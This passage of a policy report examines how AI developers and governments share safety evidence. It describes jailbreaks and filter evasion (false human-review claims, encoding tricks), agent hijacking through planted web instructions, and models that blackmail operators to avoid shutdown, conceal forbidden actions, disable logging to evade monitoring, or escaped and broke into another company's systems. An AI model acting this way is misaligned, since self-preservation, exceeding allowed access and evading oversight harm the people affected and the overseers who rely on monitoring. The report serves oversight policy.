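AISI has also combined evidence from many developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models and presented its main findings as trends, without naming companies. For example, models could complete about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks on average, up from about a tenth in early 2024. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, meaning a method of getting past the system's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests.

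An aggregate result like that last finding can change what a developer concludes from its own tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its safeguards have a hole of this kind, and that its testers would find an existing hole 60% of the time (an illustrative figure). If they find nothing, the chance of a hole falls to about 29%, which looks fairly reassuring. If the developer has learned from AISI that nearly every system has such a hole, and so starts at 95%, the same test result leaves the chance at 88%, and the sensible conclusion is that its testers need more time. AISI could share the aggregate finding without identifying any company or describing any of the holes.

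The report wouldn't have helped with most launches, because it covered two years of testing and described the industry in general. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know what AISI had found over the past few weeks in models of similar capability.

### The flaws of 2025

The most detailed accounts of what happens to a finding come from 2025, when both institutes discovered serious flaws in commercial systems. In July, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the testers found two security holes and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had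 logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day of hearing about them.

AISI attacked the safeguards that stop OpenAI's systems from helping with biological weapons, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar tests of the filters around its Claude models. The testers fooled some versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also disguised harmful exchanges in an encoding that the filters didn't recognise. This attack was so broad that Anthropic restructured its safeguards.

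Each account describes an exchange between the institutes and one company, and neither mentions a warning to anyone else. The companies published these accounts in September 2025, about two months after CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent. Officials may have warned other developers privately, and would have had good reason not to disclose it. But the available evidence suggests that competitors learned of these flaws because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to write about them.

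How much that delay mattered depends on the flaw. The holes in ChatGPT Agent were mistakes in OpenAI's own software, so the details would not have helped another company fix anything. The hijacking was a more general problem, since any agent that reads web pages and acts on them may obey instructions planted there. The encoding attack on Anthropic's filters also looks like a common hazard. A competitor with similar filters could have tried it on its own system in an afternoon, and during the delay an attacker who discovered it independently could have used it against both companies.

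The institutes probably passed some of this on without meaning to. The same British team worked on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards at around the same time, and testers who have broken one company's filter with a particular encoding will presumably try it on the next company's. OpenAI would then receive a report about a weakness in its own system without learning that the idea came from an attack on Anthropic's. This is a crude form of pooling, but it protects secrets fairly well. It helps only companies that submit their models for testing, and only when those models are tested.

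| Testing | Did testers compare or combine developers' evidence? | Known recipients of the results |
|---|---|---|
| US and UK report on o1, 2024 | Yes, using rivals' released models | OpenAI, then the public after launch |
| CAISI and AISI safeguard tests, 2025 | No sign of it in the companies' accounts | The tested company, then the public through its own account |
| AISI's trends report, 2025 | Yes, from more than 30 models | The public, in the form of trends |
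| CAISI's evaluations since June 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| AISI's report on the Astra models, 2026 | With an earlier OpenAI model | The public, about three months after GPT-6 Astra's launch |

### Why results are hard to compare

Putting test results in one table is not enough to combine them, because two institutes, or one institute testing in different months, can get different results from equally dangerous models.

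Test results can be hard to compare because companies submit models at different stages of development. A developer may submit an unfinished model and continue training it, or add safeguards after the test. If one company submits its model a month before launch and another submits a nearly final version, the second may look more dangerous just because it is further along. A pooling body would also need to know whether the company had changed the model since the test. Otherwise, it could warn rivals about a problem that no longer existed.

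Testers' effort can matter as much. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, testers who allow ten attempts and count the best will record a success 65% of the time. Better tools or more skilful instructions have a similar effect. Anthropic's early evaluations left out some of these techniques, so comparing their scores in a pool with those from a more thorough institute would have made Anthropic's models look safer than they were.

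AISI's trends report shows how much a safeguard test's result depends on the time testers have. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A team with five hours per model would have reported that only the first model's safeguards failed, while a team with ten hours would have reported that both failed. Reporting the time required is more useful than reporting either result, because it shows that the safeguards improved but can still be broken.

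CAISI often tests models without their safeguards, so its scores can't be averaged with scores that measure the risk from ordinary customers, who face those safeguards. Setup errors also make results harder to combine. In AISI's December test, one gave the Astra models more initial access to the simulated network than the testers had intended.

A pooling body could deal with much of this by recording details of each test, such as the model version, the state of its safeguards, the tools, the number of attempts and the hours spent. It could then combine only results obtained in similar ways. With five or six developers, this might leave just two or three comparable tests of any one hazard, which is still more than a company has on its own.

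A single official test for all developers would be simpler, and the NSA's classified benchmark may become one for cyber abilities. But a blind spot in any shared test could cause evaluators to miss a dangerous ability in every developer's model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement in which the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Bringing them in would take time, which is awkward when the whole review may last only 30 days. Access to AISI has a similar value, because a second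 institute with its own methods is more likely to notice what the first one missed.

### Money, staff and political control

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year. At two evaluations a month, that is at most about $400,000 for each. According to the Associated Press, one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since filled in. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. With its current budget and turnover of directors, the centre can probably test one model at a time, but combining evidence across companies requires people who remember what they saw in earlier models.

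The NSA's involvement adds expertise, at least in cybersecurity. But the Congressional Research Service warned that the executive order relies on existing funds and that the review period might be too short to identify the risks.

Critics of the White House's closer role worry that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being nearer the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move CAISI's leadership closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Both sides could be right, because a pooling body needs enough influence to get developers' attention, and developers need to trust that candid results won't be used against them politically.

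Anthropic's experience in June gives them some reason for doubt. About ten days after the order, the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). In practice, this made the model unavailable to everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it used export-control law and apparently followed a report from Amazon of a way around the model's safeguards, with no formal testing or agreed threshold. Anthropic launched a successor, Fable 5.2, in November.

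The episode is one of the few known cases in which a government received evidence about one developer's model from another company. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic but also builds its own models. Whether or not Amazon's report was accurate, a government that acts on such reports before anyone has reproduced the findings makes lagging developers more tempted to exaggerate hazards and leading ones more tempted to hide them.

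The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued later that month that the voluntary programme had turned out to be an involuntary preapproval system. Its other example was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which appeared to be available to only a small set of American companies at the government's request. In August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) likewise called the framework voluntary in name only. If they are right, few leading developers will refuse to take part, which largely solves the problem of attracting members. But a company that fears losing a launch will probably hand over only what the testers ask for and not mention other evidence, such as odd episodes during training.

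### National security and the developers left out

Developers may also worry about what else the government will do with their evidence. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to probe models for both offensive and defensive cyber uses. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that learns a model can break into a certain kind of system may want to use that capability itself, and would then have a reason not to warn anyone. Storing so many sensitive details in federal systems also creates a target for hackers.

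Detailed results about hacking ability could help foreign governments as well as lagging developers, so there is a reasonable case for keeping them secret. That case is weaker for findings about deception or poor safeguards, and it doesn't apply to the framework's rules, which are also secret. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders will not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result.

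Some developers are outsiders too. Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that the White House was urging Meta in June to submit its models. By August Meta was at least talking to officials, and Semafor listed it with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies awaiting a briefing on the framework. Smaller companies fared worse. Nolan (2026) reported critics' fears that Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, had largely been left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

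In economic models of information exchange, giving results only to contributors can encourage companies to join. The framework applies that idea poorly because it withholds even the entry requirements. Semafor noted that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Leaving out open-source developers also seems risky. They cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so they would benefit more than most from an early warning.

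CAISI can test some of these models without the developer's invitation. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. CAISI can do this kind of testing only after a model is released, and it covers only what testers can find from outside the company.

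### Making testing compulsory

Several proposals would replace voluntary testing with a legal duty. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would also require evaluation before deployment. But that bill mainly concerns discrimination by algorithms used in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, so it would produce little evidence about hacking or deception. A 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would set out frameworks for transparency and for security tests of frontier models.

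The administration probably couldn't impose such a duty alone. Just Security argued that courts would block a mandatory permit system unless an existing law supported it or Congress passed a new one. The restrictions on Fable 5 show that officials can still stop a particular model by stretching a law written for something else. A statute with a defined test and a right of appeal might therefore protect developers better than the present voluntary arrangement.

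The James Madison Institute prefers to keep testing voluntary. It says developers could agree, without any new law, to give CAISI access to models with important new abilities a few weeks before release. It argues that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The events of June support that fear, but they happened under a voluntary order, so keeping testing voluntary evidently doesn't offer much protection against political use.

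The administration has preferred voluntary pledges. In September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would check that companies were following the standards. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that in October the administration's task force declared that companies must report incidents, but named no penalties.

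Compulsory testing would mostly improve collection. Every large developer would have to take part, so none could respond to a duty to disclose by declining tests that might bring bad news. Other developers would learn nothing from the results unless the law also required the testing body to combine its findings and share some of them. Officials could try this without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14409 already lets them share assessments of cyber capability with developers where appropriate, and they could start by telling every participating company how many of the models tested in the past three months had crossed the threshold.

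## What companies report to authorities and share with one another

Government testers see the models that developers submit, but they mostly don't see what happened while a company was training a model or using it internally. Laws in California and the European Union now require companies to report some of this information, and New York and Illinois will do the same starting in January 2027. Developers also voluntarily share some of it with one another.

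### Reporting laws in three states and the European Union

Since January 2026, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define the term in almost the same words.

The definition covers four kinds of event:

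- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone is killed or hurt.
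- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and only if it shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on a similar duty for high-risk systems. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025) and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The code also covers serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment (ALLAI, 2025).

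| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Combined summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from January 2027, to the governor and legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly from January 2028, to the governor and legislative leaders |
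| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe one occurred | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Yearly, the first by January 2029, to the governor and legislature |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious harm and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | The code doesn't provide for one |

All three states also require a developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

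Under these laws, no information goes directly to other developers. They may be able to read the yearly summaries, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois one as a public report. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that California's summary will be anonymous, so readers won't learn which models were dangerous. The anonymity matters less to a rival developer than to a customer. If many models share the hazard, the rival mainly needs to know what happened and how.

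The delay is a bigger problem. An incident in January 2027 might not appear in a summary for a year in New York or two years in Illinois, and by then the model involved would be several generations old.

State officials could move faster. All three laws let them share incident reports with other parts of government, which could include CAISI, and CAISI could turn several similar reports into a warning for developers. New York's office has the most room to do something new. It can make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, and the act lets it consider extra requirements on what companies report after an incident and on plans for sharing information. It could perhaps use this to create a way to send incident information back to developers without a new statute.

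The laws also allow for a single national channel. California and New York may accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule in place of one made under their own, though New York still requires a copy. Illinois will accept one only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. With a single channel, the same staff would see every American report and be more likely to notice that two companies had described the same problem. The Trump administration's October declaration on incident reporting named no penalties and may not be the kind of federal rule the states intended.

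### Near misses and bad test results

The state laws mostly cover incidents in which somebody was hurt, so they miss a great deal of evidence about risk. For example, it isn't a critical safety incident if a developer's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen and the staff add safeguards before launch. If a model copies itself to an outside server and an engineer deletes the copy an hour later, that counts only if the model deceived the company to do it and the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

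LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the California law doesn't require companies to tell the Office of Emergency Services even about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The law does protect certain employees who report such a danger.

The exception for tests excludes still more. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in the company's own evaluations. If those evaluations were designed to bring out deception, that behaviour falls outside the definition, however alarming it was. The best-known decision of 2026 to withhold a model therefore probably produced no incident report anywhere. The exception still makes some sense, because a law that required companies to report every failed test would punish them for setting hard ones.

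Two other duties cover part of the gap. When a large developer launches a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, with redactions where necessary. This duty doesn't apply to a shelved model, which is never launched. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A shelved model that staff still use for research should appear in that summary.

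These quarterly summaries put private evidence from several developers in one government office, which is the first step in pooling. California's yearly report covers only incidents, so it has no obvious place for the summaries. New York and Illinois may include in their reports anything else they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. New York could, for example, report that three of five developers had found their internal agents hiding errors from monitors, without identifying the three. Such a report would be only as useful as the summaries companies submit, and a summary could be just a paragraph concluding that the risk is low.

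The EU collects more before a launch. Companies that sign its Code of Practice must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report includes the risks the company identified, how the model behaves, what outside evaluators found and what the company did about it. On paper, the AI Office receives bad test results from several competitors while there is still time to act on them. But the code sets out only what companies must give the AI Office, and doesn't commit the office to telling them what it has learned from their competitors.

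*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader system. It criticized existing databases, which recorded harms from products already in use, for leaving out near misses and expected risks. Under its proposal, developers would report near misses, safety test results, signs of dangerous capabilities, and failures of internal procedures. Governments would receive all of this, along with details of how companies train their models. Other developers would receive only the information about risks and safeguards, and only if they contributed their own.

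This is close to a full design for pooling, and economic models of trade associations favour its rule of reciprocity. Kolt and colleagues concede that the two kinds of information overlap. A new method of making a model follow its instructions reduces risk but also improves the product, so a company could reasonably object to giving it to competitors.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to give the federal government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

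The Frontier Model Forum argues against broad duties to report, warning that if every anomaly counts as an incident, officials will receive so many reports that they overlook the important ones. For example, if five developers each reported 200 anomalies a month and ten of those 1,000 reports mattered, an office with time to read only 100, chosen at random, would see one of the ten on average. The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels. Aviation also separates near misses from accidents, but it sends near-miss reports to an independent body instead of leaving them to the companies.

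The Forum also objects to deadlines too short for a company to find out why something happened. This seems a weaker criticism of the state laws, because New York and Illinois ask only for the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and the company can amend its report later.

### Who learned of the Hugging Face incident, and when

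In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows how slowly evidence can spread when no rule clearly requires anyone to share it.

The first signs of what OpenAI's models were doing came in late May, when a team at the company observed an agent taking part in message-board activity, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). Jackson and Ford count this among several chances OpenAI missed to spot the behaviour. Such an observation would almost certainly not have counted as a critical safety incident under Californian law, so OpenAI could keep it to itself, though it might have been the most useful warning that another developer running similar agents could have received that summer.

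*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told local police about the break-in before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, the FBI declined to comment while others called for more transparency, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

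OpenAI published the detailed account on 26 August, in a technical report released with *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, published its own report the same day.

Other developers therefore first heard of a strange attack on 16 July and learned its source five days later. They got the full story after another five weeks, about three months after OpenAI's staff had seen the first sign. Members of the Forum may have learned more in private.

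If SB 53 covered the incident, and OpenAI discovered it no later than the day the incident became public, the company had to report it to California by 5 August. The report would have reached one state office three weeks before the public account appeared. The law exempts such reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI filed one. Even if it did, competitors would learn nothing from the report until the January 2027 summary.

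### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

Companies can share safety information more directly through the Forum, whose founders gave it the task of setting up secure ways to do so when they launched it in July 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed an information-sharing agreement, which *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as voluntary and limited to serious risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

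Members can exchange three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or a way of corrupting its training data.
- **Threats** are attempts by outsiders to gain access to models or tamper with them. A member might pass on a hacking group's methods or the technical traces it leaves.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including offensive hacking, help with weapons, and the ability to act autonomously.

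Before the agreement, the Forum had helped alert researchers at other firms to several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's reports on misuse. The encoding trick that broke Anthropic's filters in 2025 is the kind of finding that firms could share this way.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement limits recipients to nine uses of the information, all tied to safety or security. For example, a member may use what it learns to improve its safeguards, design tests, detect attackers, fix vulnerabilities in its own systems or plan its response to an incident. It may also create training data to correct a known safety problem. These limits are meant partly to protect trade secrets and partly to keep the exchange within antitrust law.

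In February 2026 the Forum reported on the first year of the exchange in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used them to make their models safer. The Forum had also drawn on the exchange to produce guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, questions that either a legitimate scientist or a would-be attacker might ask. The datasets come closest to full pooling, since every member gets a product that combines what several of them knew.

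#### Who belongs

The best-supported count of the Frontier Model Forum's members as of May 2026 is six: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. The *Membership* page, in a copy from June 2025, and the May 2026 brief both name all six, and the *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists six company representatives. The Forum's homepage names only the four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but that list is probably out of date, because the Forum has announced that Amazon and Meta joined them.

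The Forum's members do not include xAI, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, or any Chinese developer. A member must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, has a record of taking safety seriously, and intends to contribute. Requiring a safety record makes it easier for members to trust each other, but it may also exclude the companies whose evidence the others would most like to see and which most need a warning. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with frontier companies outside its membership, and it was still working on this in May.

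#### What outsiders cannot check

The Forum hasn't published the agreement, and its account of the first year contains no numbers. Outsiders can't tell how many findings members shared, which members shared them, or how long they waited to do so. They also can't tell whether any member has withheld a serious finding.

These gaps make the reported results hard to interpret. Members might behave like the competitors in Toma and Butera's experiment. The Forum's statement that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" would be true even if members shared hundreds of jailbreaks that attackers would soon have found anyway and withheld the few findings that would change a rival's view of its next model.

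The Forum could address some of these doubts without revealing any secrets. It could publish how many findings members have shared in each of the three categories, how many members contributed to each category, and how long members typically take to share a finding after discovering it. Outsiders could then see, for example, whether five members had contributed jailbreaks but only one had ever reported a capability of concern.

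### Capabilities of concern and release decisions

Most of the information the Forum handles helps companies defend models they have already decided to release, but reports about capabilities of concern can affect whether a company releases a model at all. If one member tells the others that its newest model can break into well-protected networks unaided, a member with a similar model has reason to re-examine its own tests before launching.

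There is no public sign that a member has delayed, restricted or cancelled a release because of what another shared. Neither the February update nor the May brief mentions such a case. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it attributed the decision to its own tests. Companies rarely explain their decisions fully, and a member that postponed a launch because of a rival's warning would have little reason to announce it. Still, the Forum could demonstrate its value by reporting such a case without naming anyone, and it has not done so.

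The list of permitted uses may also discourage it. A member can use shared information to improve its tests and inform its internal safety policies, which would presumably cover holding a model back for more testing. But none of the nine uses mentions release decisions, so a cautious lawyer might advise against recording that the company delayed a product because of something a competitor said.

Behavioural evidence is hard to place in these categories. Hacking ability is plainly a capability, but a tendency to lie to supervisors is more of a disposition, and it could be serious even in a model with fairly ordinary abilities. The Forum might treat it as a weakness that compromises a model's safety, although its examples in that category are mainly about attacks from outside. The federal testing framework has a similar gap, so the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra may not fit naturally in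 either system. A fourth category for deception, concealment and disobedience would make clear where such evidence belongs.

### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, an arrangement that needs less trust than exchanging findings. Both published their results in August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards for each other so that the tests would measure the models more than the filters around them.

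Anthropic's researchers found that o3 behaved about as well as their own models or better in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse much more readily, including planning attacks and making drugs. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or go along with their mistaken beliefs. Every model from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid being shut down when the researchers gave it a strong motive and an easy opportunity.

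OpenAI's researchers found that the Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to catch models inventing facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept their number of false answers low. OpenAI's models answered more of the questions and got more wrong.

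The blackmail result is a good example of what pooling can do. Blackmail appeared in models from two companies with different training methods, so it is probably a common hazard, and a third developer should expect to find it too.

The refusals show why someone has to interpret combined results. A pooling body would rank Claude first if it counted false answers, but might rank it last if it counted correct ones. Anthropic also cautioned that the comparison was not exact, partly because its researchers knew their own models much better than OpenAI's.

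The exercise came too late to influence the release of any model in it, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. Neither company seems to have announced a repeat with unreleased models, probably because lending a rival a model before launch would reveal how capable it was and roughly when it was coming. That knowledge can intensify a close race.

Exchanging tests would avoid some of this. Anthropic could give OpenAI the scenarios that produced blackmail, OpenAI could run them on its unreleased model, and the two could tell a third party only whether the behaviour had appeared. The model would never leave its developer. But Anthropic would have to trust OpenAI to run the tests properly and report the result honestly, which brings back the incentive problem. A third party could run the tests instead.

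### Assessors who work with several developers

A few independent organisations already do something like this. METR has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before or around their release, and in 2025 it began to examine the companies' internal reasoning. For its report on GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to confirm a list of facts that the tests alone couldn't establish, such as whether the company had trained the model in ways that would make its visible reasoning misleading. Later that year it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It agreed with the main conclusion that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument.

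In both cases METR wrote about one company at a time. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, covering February and March 2026, combined evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR non-public information about the AI agents they used internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on a small scale without the company's knowledge or permission, but probably couldn't have kept running if the company had made a serious effort to stop them.

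This may be the closest thing to the pooling body described at the start. A single assessor collected private evidence from competitors, combined it, and published a finding they could all use about a common hazard. But the report was a periodic review of the industry, so a company about to launch a model would still have needed something more current.

Assessors can sometimes find hazards shared by several developers' models without seeing anything private. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied models that take forbidden actions and hide them, and found this behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also tested a remedy that trains a model to read and reason about rules against deception before it acts. This cut the rate of covert actions in o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but part of the drop may be because the model had also become better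 at recognising when it was being tested. Other developers could try the remedy as soon as the results were published.

Outside assessors' weakness is that they depend on the companies' permission. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before publication. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, had unusual access to a developer's failure, but Jackson and Ford found the limits of that investigation more frightening than the incident.

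An assessor that criticises one company too harshly may also lose access to the others. A legal right to the evidence would solve this, and an Illinois act comes close to creating one. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, who can see unredacted versions of everything they publish under the act. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. If two developers hired the same auditor, it would see both sets of documents. But its job would be to check whether each company had followed the rules, and confidentiality terms might well prevent it from comparing the two sets.

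### Sharing without triggering a duty to report

The Frontier Model Forum warns lawmakers against making companies report information to the government because they shared it with other companies. It argues that companies would then share less and the early warnings would disappear. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Forum stressed that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

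This could happen under the New York and Illinois laws. The 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. Suppose company A notices that a model has switched off part of its logging, assumes this was a software fault, and mentions it to other members of the Forum. Company B replies that it investigated the same behavior and found that its model had switched off logging deliberately to avoid monitoring. A may now have reason to believe that its own model deceived it, and must consider whether to file a report. If A had said nothing, it would have had no such duty. The better the exchange works, the more often this will happen, so a company's lawyers may prefer that it not ask other members about such episodes.

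The opposite worry is that a voluntary body will omit whatever embarrasses its members. They pay for the Forum, they decide what to send it, and nobody outside can check. The late-May observation at OpenAI is the kind of evidence that the Forum thinks voluntary channels handle best. But a company can't share a warning it has failed to recognise, and sharing one it recognised late means admitting the failure to its closest competitors. New York and Illinois, by contrast, require large developers to report critical safety incidents, and a developer that fails to do so can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

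The Forum's concern has merit, but it applies to few cases at present. Most jailbreaks, threats and alarming test results fall far short of the legal definition of an incident, so members can discuss them without triggering a duty to report. The concern would become more serious if lawmakers extended the definition to near misses, as critics of the current laws want. Fear of bad publicity or a lawsuit probably keeps companies quiet more than the penalties do, since a million dollars is trivial to a company worth hundreds of billions.

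Lawmakers could create a safe harbour for companies that share safety evidence with one another, while still requiring them to report real incidents. It could prevent regulators from using what a company said in the exchange as evidence against it, and could give the company extra time to investigate a problem it first learned of from a competitor. The European Commission has taken a step in this direction by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that the principle has not yet been proven in practice.

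A safe harbour wouldn't stop members from leaving things out, so someone would have to check. The Illinois auditors could do it, but the act requires them to review a company's safety framework and published reports, and the incident-reporting duty is in a separate part of the act. If lawmakers extended the audit, an auditor could compare a developer's internal log of incidents and near misses with what the developer had sent to the state and to the Forum. The auditor could then publish the number of serious entries the developer had sent to neither, without describing any of them.

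## How medicine, aviation, nuclear power and banking pooled rivals' safety data

Regulators and trade bodies in older industries have spent decades persuading competitors to share evidence they would rather keep private. Efforts in four of these industries resemble what a pooling body for AI would have to do. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combined drug companies' trials of antidepressants in young people. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others, and the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme pools airlines' flight data. Nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In the Shared National Credit review, bank regulators compare how different banks rate the same loan.

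| | Medicine | Aviation | Nuclear power | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the evidence | The regulator | NASA and a non-profit contractor | The industry's own institute | Three regulators together |
| Why companies contribute | Law, plus extra patent life for running trials | Protection from penalties, and comparison with others | Pressure from peers, and access to insurance | Law |
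| What competitors get back | A public finding and a warning on every product | Safety studies and anonymous averages | Reports of events, and inspections | One rating for each loan |
| Effect on safety | Risk measured, benefit of the warning disputed | Large gains, mostly before ASIAS began | Large gains with several causes | Unknown |

### Twenty-four trials of antidepressants

Drug companies ran many of the trials to get six extra months of patent protection, which the United States offered for testing a drug in children. The Carlat Report's *Suicide Risk and Antidepressants* points out that a company only had to submit two studies that met basic design criteria. It earned nothing more for doing them carefully. The FDA received the results whether or not the company published them, and its reviewers examined both published and unpublished results, according to *FDA Warnings On Antidepressants*.

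The reviewers combined 24 trials of nine drugs, with more than 4,400 patients in all. Each trial compared a drug with a placebo for up to four months. The FDA found that about 4% of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. No patient in the trials died by suicide.

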